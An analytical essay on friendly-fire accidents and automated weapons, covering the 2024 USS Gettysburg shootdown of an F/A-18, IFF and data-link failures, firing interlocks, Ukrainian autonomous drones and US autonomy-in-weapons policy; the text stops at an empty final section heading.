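In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour battle when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, concludes that AI should inform such decisions but never make them in close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. But on a wartime street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers decide which by reading behaviour and context. In his view, a machine only compares patterns, and more data will not turn that into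 judgement. He rejects the view, which he associates with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that data and computing power will close such gaps.

Ramos's own story supports part of the case for machines. An experienced leader with good troops and several sources of information made the wrong call, and Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. People also get tired, and the National Audit Office listed fatigue among the reasons night fighting increases the risk of friendly fire. Software can repeat the same check in the twentieth hour as in the first, and its developers can test it on thousands of difficult cases before anyone's life depends on it.

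The air attacks also offer some support. In 2001 a program could have rejected coordinates that matched the caller's own position. In 2014, when the crew looked for strobes, a display could have warned them that the sensor couldn't detect any. Neither check needs a trained classifier or a judgement about anyone's intentions. The A-10 attack is a harder test, because a classifier trained to recognise orange panels from 12,000 feet might have corrected the pilots, but one trained without such examples could have made the same mistake.

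Ramos is less convincing when he says that targets in the sky are easy to tell apart. The Black Hawk and Patriot shootdowns happened in skies far less cluttered than a street. If such errors justify keeping a person in charge on the ground, they also justify it in the air.

A human decision does not guarantee much by itself either. The loss of the Tornado showed that the person needs time and some information that the machine has not already used. A machine likewise needs information that the person lacks. In Khowst, the intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion, and a program that received only those reports would probably have reached it too. To be useful, the program would have needed something the platoon leader did not have, such as the current positions of the other Rangers on the ridge.

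## The US Navy jet shot down in 2024 and the shootdowns of 2026

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18F jets that were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed the other jet. The cruiser had several systems that should have shown its crew where friendly aircraft were, but some had failed and the people on duty did not know it.

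A year later the Navy released a redacted 152-page report on its investigation of the shootdown. The US military appears to have published nothing comparable about the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. It has only begun to investigate an F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026.

### Seven days out of 45

Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for the Truman's strike group, the warships and aircraft that sail with the carrier, while an officer on the Truman controlled the fighters. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, calls this a small but crucial disconnect. The people firing missiles and the people directing jets could work safely only if the two ships coordinated well.

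The strike group's crews had little practice working together. The Navy cut their joint training at sea before the deployment from ten planned days to two because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). One strike group official told investigators that the crews never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. It entered the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before it fired on the jets.

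The cruiser also took no part in planning the group's first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who studied the Navy's report, writes that the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which the fighters and the ship would hand targets to each other. Investigators found that the watch team in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, did not understand when the strike would happen or how the jets would return.

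### How two friendly jets became "unknown"

Link 16, the radio data network over which US and allied units share tracks and their own positions, was the first system to fail that evening. Gettysburg's crew reported losing it at 6:15 p.m. Greenwich time, two minutes before the strike aircraft took off. According to Air Force Times, it came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shootdown, so the long outage can't explain the mistake by itself. But the link had been dropping out for days, and investigators also listed a problem with the messages each aircraft sends to report its position and identity.

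The outage came while the plan was changing. The Houthis responded to the strike sooner than expected, with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This left Gettysburg with more friendly aircraft to track than its crew had planned for. Captain Justin Hodges, the cruiser's commander, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

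The second failure was in IFF. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in Mode 5, the successor to the encrypted Mode 4. Sometimes the screens showed old replies, and sometimes no Mode 5 replies at all. In the last five hours, the system failed and had to restart five times. Nobody reported this to the strike group, whose standing orders required every American ship to have working IFF. The group had earlier warning of a wider problem. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for working with other units.

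Several crew members told investigators that the IFF often broke down. But the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that it was broken then, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The watch was changing as the jets came back. An operator who knows that a system is unreliable still doesn't know whether to believe the screen at a particular moment. The daily resets also look like practical drift, since the crew had come to work around a fault that the rules treated as serious.

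The third problem was limited radar coverage. The cruiser had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before it launched the missiles because one of its helicopters was landing. The E-2D, a radar plane flying overhead, had a radar fault at the same time.

Fighters, refuelling aircraft and the E-2D were still in the air, but by then the watch believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser's crew tagged two of the returning jets as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. It was plausible to expect missiles, as the strike group had already shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

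| Source of information | What it could have shown | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | The jets' own reports of who and where they were | Repeated outages and a fault in those reports |
| IFF | A coded reply from each jet | Intermittent failures that the watch did not know about |
| The cruiser's radar | A continuous track of each returning jet | Reduced cover while the helicopter landed |
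| The E-2D | A second radar view from above | A radar fault |
| The carrier | That the lead jet had checked in to land | The information did not stop the cruiser from firing |

These sources were less independent than they look. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the same combat system, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one program on the ship handled Link 16 position reports, Mode 5 replies and reports from the electronic-warfare operators, and that all three kinds of message tended to get stuck in it. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote months before the Navy released its findings. If he is right, a fault in that program could hide a friendly jet in several ways at once.

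Eyer also describes two people on the cruiser who correctly identified the jet. One operator received a valid IFF reply from it, but after the helicopter landing the radar detected the jet afresh and someone labelled it a hostile missile. Similarly, in 1994 the Black Hawks' track lost its friendly label after the radar stopped detecting them. The second person on the cruiser recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer thinks a spoken warning might have prevented the shootdown.

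### Forty seconds between missiles

At 11:23 p.m. Greenwich time, early morning in the Red Sea, the cruiser detected the two contacts. About a minute later, the cruiser's crew announced by radio that it was engaging the first in self-defence. The jet was flying at about 2,000 feet and 300 knots. It had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, and its crew had switched off its electronic-warfare equipment for landing. The jet's crew saw the missile launch and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them.

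About 40 seconds after the first launch, Gettysburg fired at the second jet, which was five nautical miles behind. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept one hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it. The cruiser's own helicopter was close by when the second missile launched, and nobody had warned its crew about either launch.

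The first person on the strike group's staff to notice the mistake was a military lawyer, who saw at 11:25 that the display now showed the supposed missile as a friendly track. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group's admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

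The five-minute delay did not cause the loss of the first jet, which was already under attack when the alarm was raised. A prompt order probably would not have stopped the second launch either. If noticing the mistake, telling the watch captain, giving the order and getting an operator on the cruiser to act on it each took 15 seconds, the order would have taken effect after a minute, 20 seconds too late. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation nevertheless found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That finding is fairer if it is based on the chance the carrier's staff had to object when the cruiser announced the first engagement than if it is based on the assumption that they could correct a mistake within 40 seconds.

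The delay mattered most for the third jet. For several minutes after the first report, the strike group gave no order that protected it, and it escaped only because the cruiser's crew did not fire at it.

Shukla traces part of the problem to "command by negation", under which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. A superior's silence is enough to let a shot go ahead, as it was with the officer aboard the AWACS in 1994. The Navy has a good reason to work this way, since a ship may have only about a minute to stop a cruise missile. But superiors can prevent a mistaken shot only if they are paying attention, have accurate information and can reach the subordinate. Shukla argues that a group with known faults in its IFF and data links needed tighter control.

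A ship could stop firing sooner if the warning did not have to pass through a superior. The Navy already has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. When any authorised user gave that word, the ship's software could block new launches until an officer had reviewed the target and released the block. An enemy who learned to fake the call could stop the ship from launching, much as the German tanks near Osheim silenced the American guns in 1945, so the call would need authentication. A pause could also let a real missile through. Blocking only launches at tracks that a second sensor had not confirmed would reduce that risk.

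A more automated ship could launch the second missile one second after the first, so its designers would have to build in a pause, for example by requiring new authorisation for each target.

### The captain and the software

The investigation placed most of the blame on Hodges. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), it found the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him recover it. But they also found that he had been able to understand and reduce the problems with the ship's equipment and the crew's skills.

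The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three causes, all human: the cruiser and the group had trained together too little, the group lacked cohesion, and nobody on the cruiser gave "forceful backup", meaning nobody spoke up firmly enough to stop a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF or software. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, which fits the investigation's findings only if a software fault doesn't count as mechanical.

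On the day of the release, however, a Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it across the fleet. According to Station HYPO, the software had reached Gettysburg with several faults that nobody had disclosed to the ship. A captain can't plan around a fault he doesn't know about, but the IFF problem occurred eleven times a day, and Gettysburg's crew could have reported it without knowing its cause.

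More than 30 American warships fought in these operations, and many of them presumably had the same software. If only Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, the software fault can't have been enough to cause a shootdown by itself. The other captains may never have faced a shift change, a helicopter landing and returning jets all at once while working with a group they hardly knew, so this doesn't prove that Gettysburg's captain was more careless. Some near misses also ended well by luck. Business Insider notes that in February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone in the same area, but the missiles didn't reach it because of a technical malfunction.

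Hodges decided to fire, and it is reasonable to hold him responsible. But his error does not fully explain the shootdown. A new captain would have had the same IFF system, and so would the captains of the other ships. The investigation also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. As in 1994, the information existed but did not reach the person deciding whether to shoot.

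The admission by Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, may be more useful for prevention. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group from its equipment and its lack of proficiency in a combat zone. A ship can manage with either faulty IFF or an unfamiliar flying plan, but Gettysburg had both, and someone above the ship needed to look at the two problems together.

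It is hard to tell whether the Navy acted on this. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Several news reports say the Navy relieved him, but Station HYPO says he was not fired and left in an ordinary change of command. The Navy redacted the names of those responsible and any punishments. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," a senior officer told reporters. Some of the aviators had already shared their own accounts with squadron mates, and the accounts then spread on social media. Investigators found that these aviators were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat.

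### Detecting a broken identification system

Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. This was automation bias, but telling people to be more sceptical helps only if they know which display to doubt. When the IFF is broken, the lack of a friendly reply is not evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Similarly, the B-1B crew in 2014 saw no strobes, but this was not evidence that no friendly troops were there, because their sensor could not detect strobes.

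With an intermittent fault, silence is still weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friendly jet answers a working IFF 95 percent of the time, that a missile never answers, and that before sending the query the crew thinks either is equally likely. Suppose also that each of the five failures in the last five hours lasted ten minutes, so that the system was down for a sixth of the time. A friend would then stay silent with probability

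1/6 + (5/6 × 0.05) = 0.21,

about four times as often as with a working system. The chance that a silent contact is a friend depends on what the crew knows about its own equipment:

| What the crew knows | Chance that a silent contact is a friend |
|---|---|
| Believes the IFF is working | 5% |
| Knows it is down a sixth of the time, but not whether it is down now | 17% |
| Knows it is down now | 50% |

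The watch could have moved from the first row to the second by using the ship's log. Reaching the third requires a live check of the equipment, which a computer could do by repeatedly querying known friendly aircraft. If four of them are in the air and each independently fails to answer 5 percent of the time, all four will fail to answer the same query only once in 160,000 tries. A fault on the ship is much more likely, so the display could show "IFF not working" instead of "no reply".

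The check would have to cover the whole path to the operator's screen. If Station HYPO is right that replies reached the ship and then got stuck in its software, a test of the antenna would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, an AI system that helps to choose targets can't learn to tell a silent aircraft from a broken receiver if its input records only "reply" or "no reply", however many examples its developers give it.

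Aegis, the combat system that links the cruiser's radar, computers and missiles, has a safeguard that also depends on IFF. According to Station HYPO, Aegis automatically queries a target before any launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. But a broken IFF delivers no reply, so the safeguard fails without warning. The Patriots' standby setting in 2003 did not have this weakness because it did not depend on identification.

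The opposite rule would forbid any launch unless the ship had recently confirmed that its IFF was working. This would probably have saved the jet, but it would leave a ship with a broken IFF unable to defend itself against a real missile. A compromise would require a second source, such as the carrier's list of aircraft on approach, whenever the check fails. The cruiser fired little more than a minute after detecting the jets, so a phone call might take too long and the list would have to reach the ship as data.

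### Fixes without published results

Between the shootdown and December 2025, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The official who described the IFF fault as fleet-wide said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software problems. Another official told Breaking Defense that he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything that could go wrong.

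These figures measure effort, and the Navy does not seem to have published any measure of the effect. *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, April 2026) reports that Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, whose office is responsible for ships' combat systems, said automated testing and virtual copies of those systems now help the Navy get software changes to deployed ships faster. His main example was defence against drones, and he gave no figures for IFF. Faster updates would help with a fault like Gettysburg's, but if testing missed a new fault, they would also deliver it to the fleet sooner.

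A few days of logs from a repaired ship would show whether the repair had fixed the worst of the IFF problem. Shootdowns are too rare to use as a measure, but Gettysburg's log gives a baseline of eleven IFF failures a day. If failures occurred at random and the repair had changed nothing, the chance of a day without one would be e^−11, or about one in 60,000. The effect of the training is harder to measure, but the Navy could use exercises to record how often a crew notices that its IFF has failed and how long a cease-fire order takes to reach the person who can fire.

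In the meantime, the loss of trust limited the strike group's operations. Shukla writes that the group flew far less after the shootdown and adopted more restrictive procedures for air and missile defence.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Friendly fire brought down more American jets during the 2026 war with Iran. Officials have said very little about how, and most details come from unnamed sources quoted in the press.

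| | Kuwait, March 2026 | Strait of Hormuz, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost | Three F-15Es | One F-16 |
| Official explanation | Friendly fire, with no account of how | "Incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (preliminary) |
| Press reports of the shooter | A Kuwaiti F/A-18 or a Kuwaiti Patriot | A second F-16 |
| Completed inquiry | None known | Investigation under way |

Soon after the Kuwait shootdowns, New Lines Magazine reported that the governments had acknowledged friendly fire but given no specifics while they investigated. It cited a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, but said most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. Preventing a repeat depends partly on which it was. If it was the fighter, investigators need to know what the pilot saw and what controllers had told him, as in the Black Hawk case. If it was a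 Patriot, they need to know how its computer labelled the jets and whether the battery was in automatic mode. The loss of three aircraft suggests a shared cause, such as a missing code or a crew convinced an attack was under way, but that kind of cause is possible with either shooter.

New Lines presents the incident as a warning about AI, on the grounds that a Patriot's software is supposed to recognise American and allied aircraft and not target them. That makes the Patriot an automated weapon, but the software blamed for the 2003 shootdowns applied fixed criteria and had not learned from examples. No official account shows that a trained AI model helped select the F-15Es as targets, and if a Kuwaiti pilot shot them down, the Patriot's software had no part in it either. The concern about automated weapons is reasonable, but the Kuwait case is weak evidence for it until somebody establishes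 what fired and why.

The official record on the F-16 is slightly better. The jet went down near the coast of Oman on a Friday, and the pilot ejected and survived. US Central Command first explained the crash publicly two days later, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). Its statement, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had launched drones and missiles towards commercial ships and American forces. Central Command called this a preliminary assessment and said a full investigation was continuing.

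The Jerusalem Post's *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz* notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine had already reported a day earlier that investigators suspected friendly fire. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the leading theory was a shot from a second F-16, with an Iranian air-defence missile as the alternative. Central Command's statement makes the Iranian missile much less likely, but it does not identify the other aircraft. It is also unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before the pilot ejected.

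Neither case shows whether the Navy's repairs to Aegis worked, since nobody has suggested that an American ship fired on these jets. "Incorrect targeting" could describe either of two kinds of accident near Hormuz. A pilot may have mistaken the F-16 for an enemy, in which case better identification before the shot might have prevented it. Or someone may have correctly fired at an Iranian drone, and the missile then homed in on the F-16, as a Patriot interceptor may have done with Nathan White's jet in 2003. In that case, the shooter could have identified every aircraft correctly and still hit the F-16.

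## Weapons confined by limits on where and when they fire

An interlock prevents a weapon from firing under set conditions, however the weapon identifies its target. The Patriots' standby setting did this in 2003. Similarly, a metal stop can keep a ship's gun from pointing at the ship's own mast, even if the radar is faulty and the crew is confused. If a missile meant for an Iranian drone homed in on the F-16 near Hormuz, an interlock might have saved the jet.

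Interlocks limit where, when or for how long a weapon can fire. They can still work when IFF is broken or a trained classifier has learned the wrong label. But they usually depend on a measurement of their own, such as a distance, an angle or a position, and that measurement can be wrong.

### Torpedoes that turned back

Early on 25 October 1944, the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo broke the surface, curved to the left and circled back. Richard O'Kane, the captain, ordered emergency speed and tried to swing the stern clear, but the torpedo hit about 20 seconds after launch. Of the 87 men aboard, 78 died. Nobody could examine the torpedo afterwards, so the cause is uncertain, but the usual explanations are a jammed rudder or a faulty gyroscope, the spinning wheel that holds a torpedo on course.

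Another submarine, Tullibee, had probably sunk in the same way north of Palau that March. It fired two torpedoes at a ship in a convoy, and an explosion destroyed the submarine a minute or two later. The only survivor, gunner's mate Clifford Kuykendall, knew roughly where the Japanese escorts were and inferred that they could not have caused the explosion, which is plausible but not certain.

American torpedoes already had a safeguard that kept the warhead from arming until the torpedo had travelled a minimum distance, so it could not explode just outside the tube. This did not help against a circling torpedo, because the mechanism measured distance travelled through the water, not distance from the submarine. Tang's torpedo ran at about 29 knots, so it covered roughly 300 metres in 20 seconds. If its path was close to a circle, it was never more than about 95 metres (300 ÷ π) from where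 it started, yet it had travelled far enough to arm.

A limit on turning can protect a vessel from its own torpedo circling back. The gyroscope gives the torpedo a fixed direction to compare its heading with, and an anti-circular-run device stops the motor or disarms the warhead if the torpedo turns too far. In 1944, the torpedoes on American destroyers already had a mechanical guard against circular runs, but the types that submarines used did not. Later submarine torpedoes had such a device, and crews also used it when a torpedo started running inside its tube. The captain could turn the whole submarine around, and the device would shut the torpedo down.

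The turn limit needs no information about ships in the area. Its main drawback is that it may shut down a working torpedo that is chasing a target back towards the submarine. It also protects only the submarine that fired, since a friendly ship straight ahead is inside the permitted angle.

### Guns that fired past their targets

Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles in the last seconds before impact, has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system. In automatic mode, it uses its own radar to find objects whose speed and course make them a threat to the ship, and fires at them. Cut-outs stop it from firing into the ship's structure.

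On 25 February 1991, Iraqi crews launched two anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. A Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, which was two or three miles away, but nobody died. The Pentagon later listed the case among the war's friendly-fire incidents and attributed it to the gun firing at the chaff.

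Jarrett's cut-outs kept its Phalanx from hitting Jarrett itself, but nothing blocked fire in the direction of the Missouri. Limiting how far away targets could be would not have been enough, because Phalanx is effective against missiles only out to about a mile, but its bullets carry several times as far. The Navy had seen a worse accident 16 months earlier, when a Phalanx on USS El Paso shot down a practice drone and kept firing at the wreck as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

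Blocking a gun from firing towards a neighbouring ship would remove little of its field of fire. A ship 270 metres long, seen side-on from 4 kilometres, takes up about 4 degrees of the horizon. But a cut-out for a mast can be a fixed piece of metal, while a computer has to keep recalculating one for another ship. If the other ship moved sideways at 15 knots and its last reported position were two minutes old, it would be about 13 degrees from where the computer had it, and the cut-out would cover empty sea instead of the ship.

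In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx gun either locked onto the aircraft or followed the cable up to it from the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. The investigation found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. The only safeguard was that officer's judgment of when to fire. A block on firing until a second person or a radar had confirmed the aircraft's distance would have prevented the shootdown in either case.

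The worst accident of this kind happened on 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. A twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round without a target and fired along the line of guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. The board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, the shearing of a small pin in the mechanism that switched the gun between motor and hand drive. Early press reports had described a computerised gun running out of control.

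Any limits the crew had set on the gun's arc of fire did not work once the drive failed. A physical stop, or a switch that cut the firing circuit when the barrels left the safe arc, would not have depended on the drive. Similarly, if the software that chooses an AI weapon's targets also enforces its limits on fire, one fault can make both functions fail.

### Automatic firing switched off in Ukraine

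DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns with software that detects and tracks people. In 2025 an employee, named only as Vadym, told BBC Ukraine that the guns could also fire automatically, but the company kept this function disabled because of the risk of friendly fire. The software might mistake a Ukrainian soldier for an enemy if their uniforms were similar. Vadym said the company needed more experience and feedback from troops before it would know when automatic fire was safe. Shevchuk retells the interview in *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*.

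The company has since added a three-camera system meant to help the operator identify targets faster and more accurately, according to Litnarovych in *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision*. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons because a false positive could lead to friendly fire.

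A disabled function is a strong interlock while it stays disabled. But unlike a metal stop, DevDroid's interlock is a setting that somebody can reverse, and Vadym's comments suggest the company expects to reverse it eventually. His account covers one manufacturer at one time, so it does not establish what Ukrainian units were doing in 2026.

### The area where everything was a target

A different Ukrainian project relied almost entirely on limiting where its drones attacked. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that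 there was no connection to the drones and that "everything it sees will be killed". People flew other drones over the area afterwards and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes before they began to search. Friendly troops were safe only if they were outside the search area. The model had to find people and vehicles, but it did not have to tell a Ukrainian uniform from a Russian one, which was the problem that had made DevDroid cautious.

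In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, flight instructor Roman Svitan offered another reason why the drones could not harm their own side: they start searching for targets well past the point of return, when they have too little energy to fly back. Low charge is a good interlock in principle, because no software error can recharge a battery. But a drone that cannot get back to its launch site may still be able to reach friendly soldiers well forward of that site. A drone launched 2 kilometres behind its own front line, which starts searching after 5 kilometres, is only 3 kilometres from friendly positions. The battery limit protects those positions only if the drone can no longer fly that far.

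Svitan also described the mode as software that starts when a drone loses communication. That would be much more dangerous than a mode that starts after a set distance, because a drone can lose its link anywhere, including above its own troops. The two descriptions may refer to different versions. Requiring both conditions would be safer, because a drone that lost its link before flying the set distance would land or crash without searching.

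The evidence for the test is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Drones without a data link may also leave no video or operator logs, so if one of the ten had hit a Ukrainian position, investigators might have had little evidence to examine. dev.ua's sources say the government prohibits AI from controlling the final stage of attacks on people, and Kokhanovskyy says such restrictions have kept the project from progressing since. The test had no reported friendly casualties, but one small test is very weak evidence of how often a larger force would have them.

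### Drones lost to their own side

Both armies lose drones to their own jammers and gunners. A jammer that blocks a band of radio frequencies cuts off every drone using that band, and soldiers who live under constant drone attack often shoot at anything overhead. There seems to be no reliable public count of these losses. A pilot whose video cuts out can rarely tell whose jammer caused it, so even a unit that wanted to report these losses honestly would struggle to do so.

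Ukrainian developers have tried to make IFF transponders small and cheap enough for drones. The US Army's plan to put them on tanks ended because it needed too many sets, and drones pose the same problem. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Even at $50 each, transponders would have added almost $100 million to that year's production costs, and many of the drones fly only once. Each reply a transponder sends also gives the enemy a signal to detect.

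CSIS reports that Ukrainian authorities increasingly require drones to connect to a common picture of the battlefield, and that the long-term aim is to give every autonomous system real-time data on friendly movements. Soldiers could use the same picture to avoid jamming or shooting their own drones. But a drone that has cut its link to resist jamming can't receive updates, so it has only the positions loaded before takeoff, which become outdated as friendly forces move.

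### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a person can override, so a Patriot in automatic mode would count.

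The directive makes limits on time and place a general requirement. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must stop the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.

The directive sets no maximum area or duration, however. Gallego (2026), a US senator who wrote to the Pentagon about the directive, summarised it as ensuring that these weapons are "geographically delimited in use", but a commander could choose a large zone for a long time. Longer durations greatly increase the risk to friendly forces. If friendly patrols wander into a zone at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one enters within T hours is 1 − e^(−T/10). That is under 2 percent for a ten-minute flight and 91 percent for a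 full day. Mines are the extreme case because they may stay active for years, and the directive does not apply to them.

The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Because this definition depends on what people intended, it covers both a weapon that mistakes a friend for an enemy and one that recognises a friend and attacks anyway. IFF addresses only the first case, but a limit on where a weapon can fire may prevent both, provided the weapon can't change the limit.

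The directive states that reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and does not mean never firing. It therefore does not demand the lowest possible risk, and it gives no number for what is acceptable.

### Who has to pass the review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The first time, the officials must check, among other things, that the design and intended use account for risks to "non-targets". But the directive exempts weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. The exemption therefore covers Patriot and Phalanx, the kinds of automated weapon with the best-documented record of hitting their own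 side.

One reason for the exemption is that these weapons are essential against attacks too fast for people to handle. Another is that they still have to meet the directive's requirements on testing and on limits of time and area. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Phalanx accidents suggest that an operator's presence and a defensive purpose are weak reasons to expect fewer friendly-fire accidents. They do not show that the exemption caused harm, because they happened before the first directive existed.

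Little is public about the review. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In 2023 an official told the same outlet that the process had started but would not discuss it because it was classified. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress addressed notification of these waivers in the defence act for 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

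### The rewrite of 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. An opinion piece published the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, treated the update as still to come. By early December there was no clear public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

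The memorandum favours faster adoption, but it also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor them and take corrective action as needed. A drone with no link, like those in the Ukrainian test, would be hard to fit under that definition, because nobody can monitor or correct it in flight. A late order to cease fire is dangerous even when a crew can receive it, and this drone could not receive one at all. The Pentagon could argue that limits set before launch are enough control, so the new directive would be clearer if it said whether they are.

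The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops rely on without federal knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could still deliver a gun to the US military with automatic fire switched off, as DevDroid does in Ukraine, but could not keep sole control of that interlock. The requirement prevents a supplier from disarming troops in a war, but it also means that military officers would decide whether to enable automatic fire, possibly under the pressure of combat.

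Gallego worried that a hurried rewrite would weaken testing and lead to friendly fire. He also wrote that an adversary might manipulate a weapon to cause an accident, hoping the host country would then restrict American bases or flights. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, was less alarmed. He told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". But Horowitz was describing the memorandum, while Gallego was worried about a directive that the Pentagon had not yet written.

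Congress might also put some of these protections into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require a way to stop each weapon, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. It would also create a central database of failures and near misses, which could be the most useful part for preventing friendly fire because shootdowns are too rare to measure progress by. In the summer it was uncertain whether the draft would become law, and the House version was less specific.

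### When friends are inside the zone

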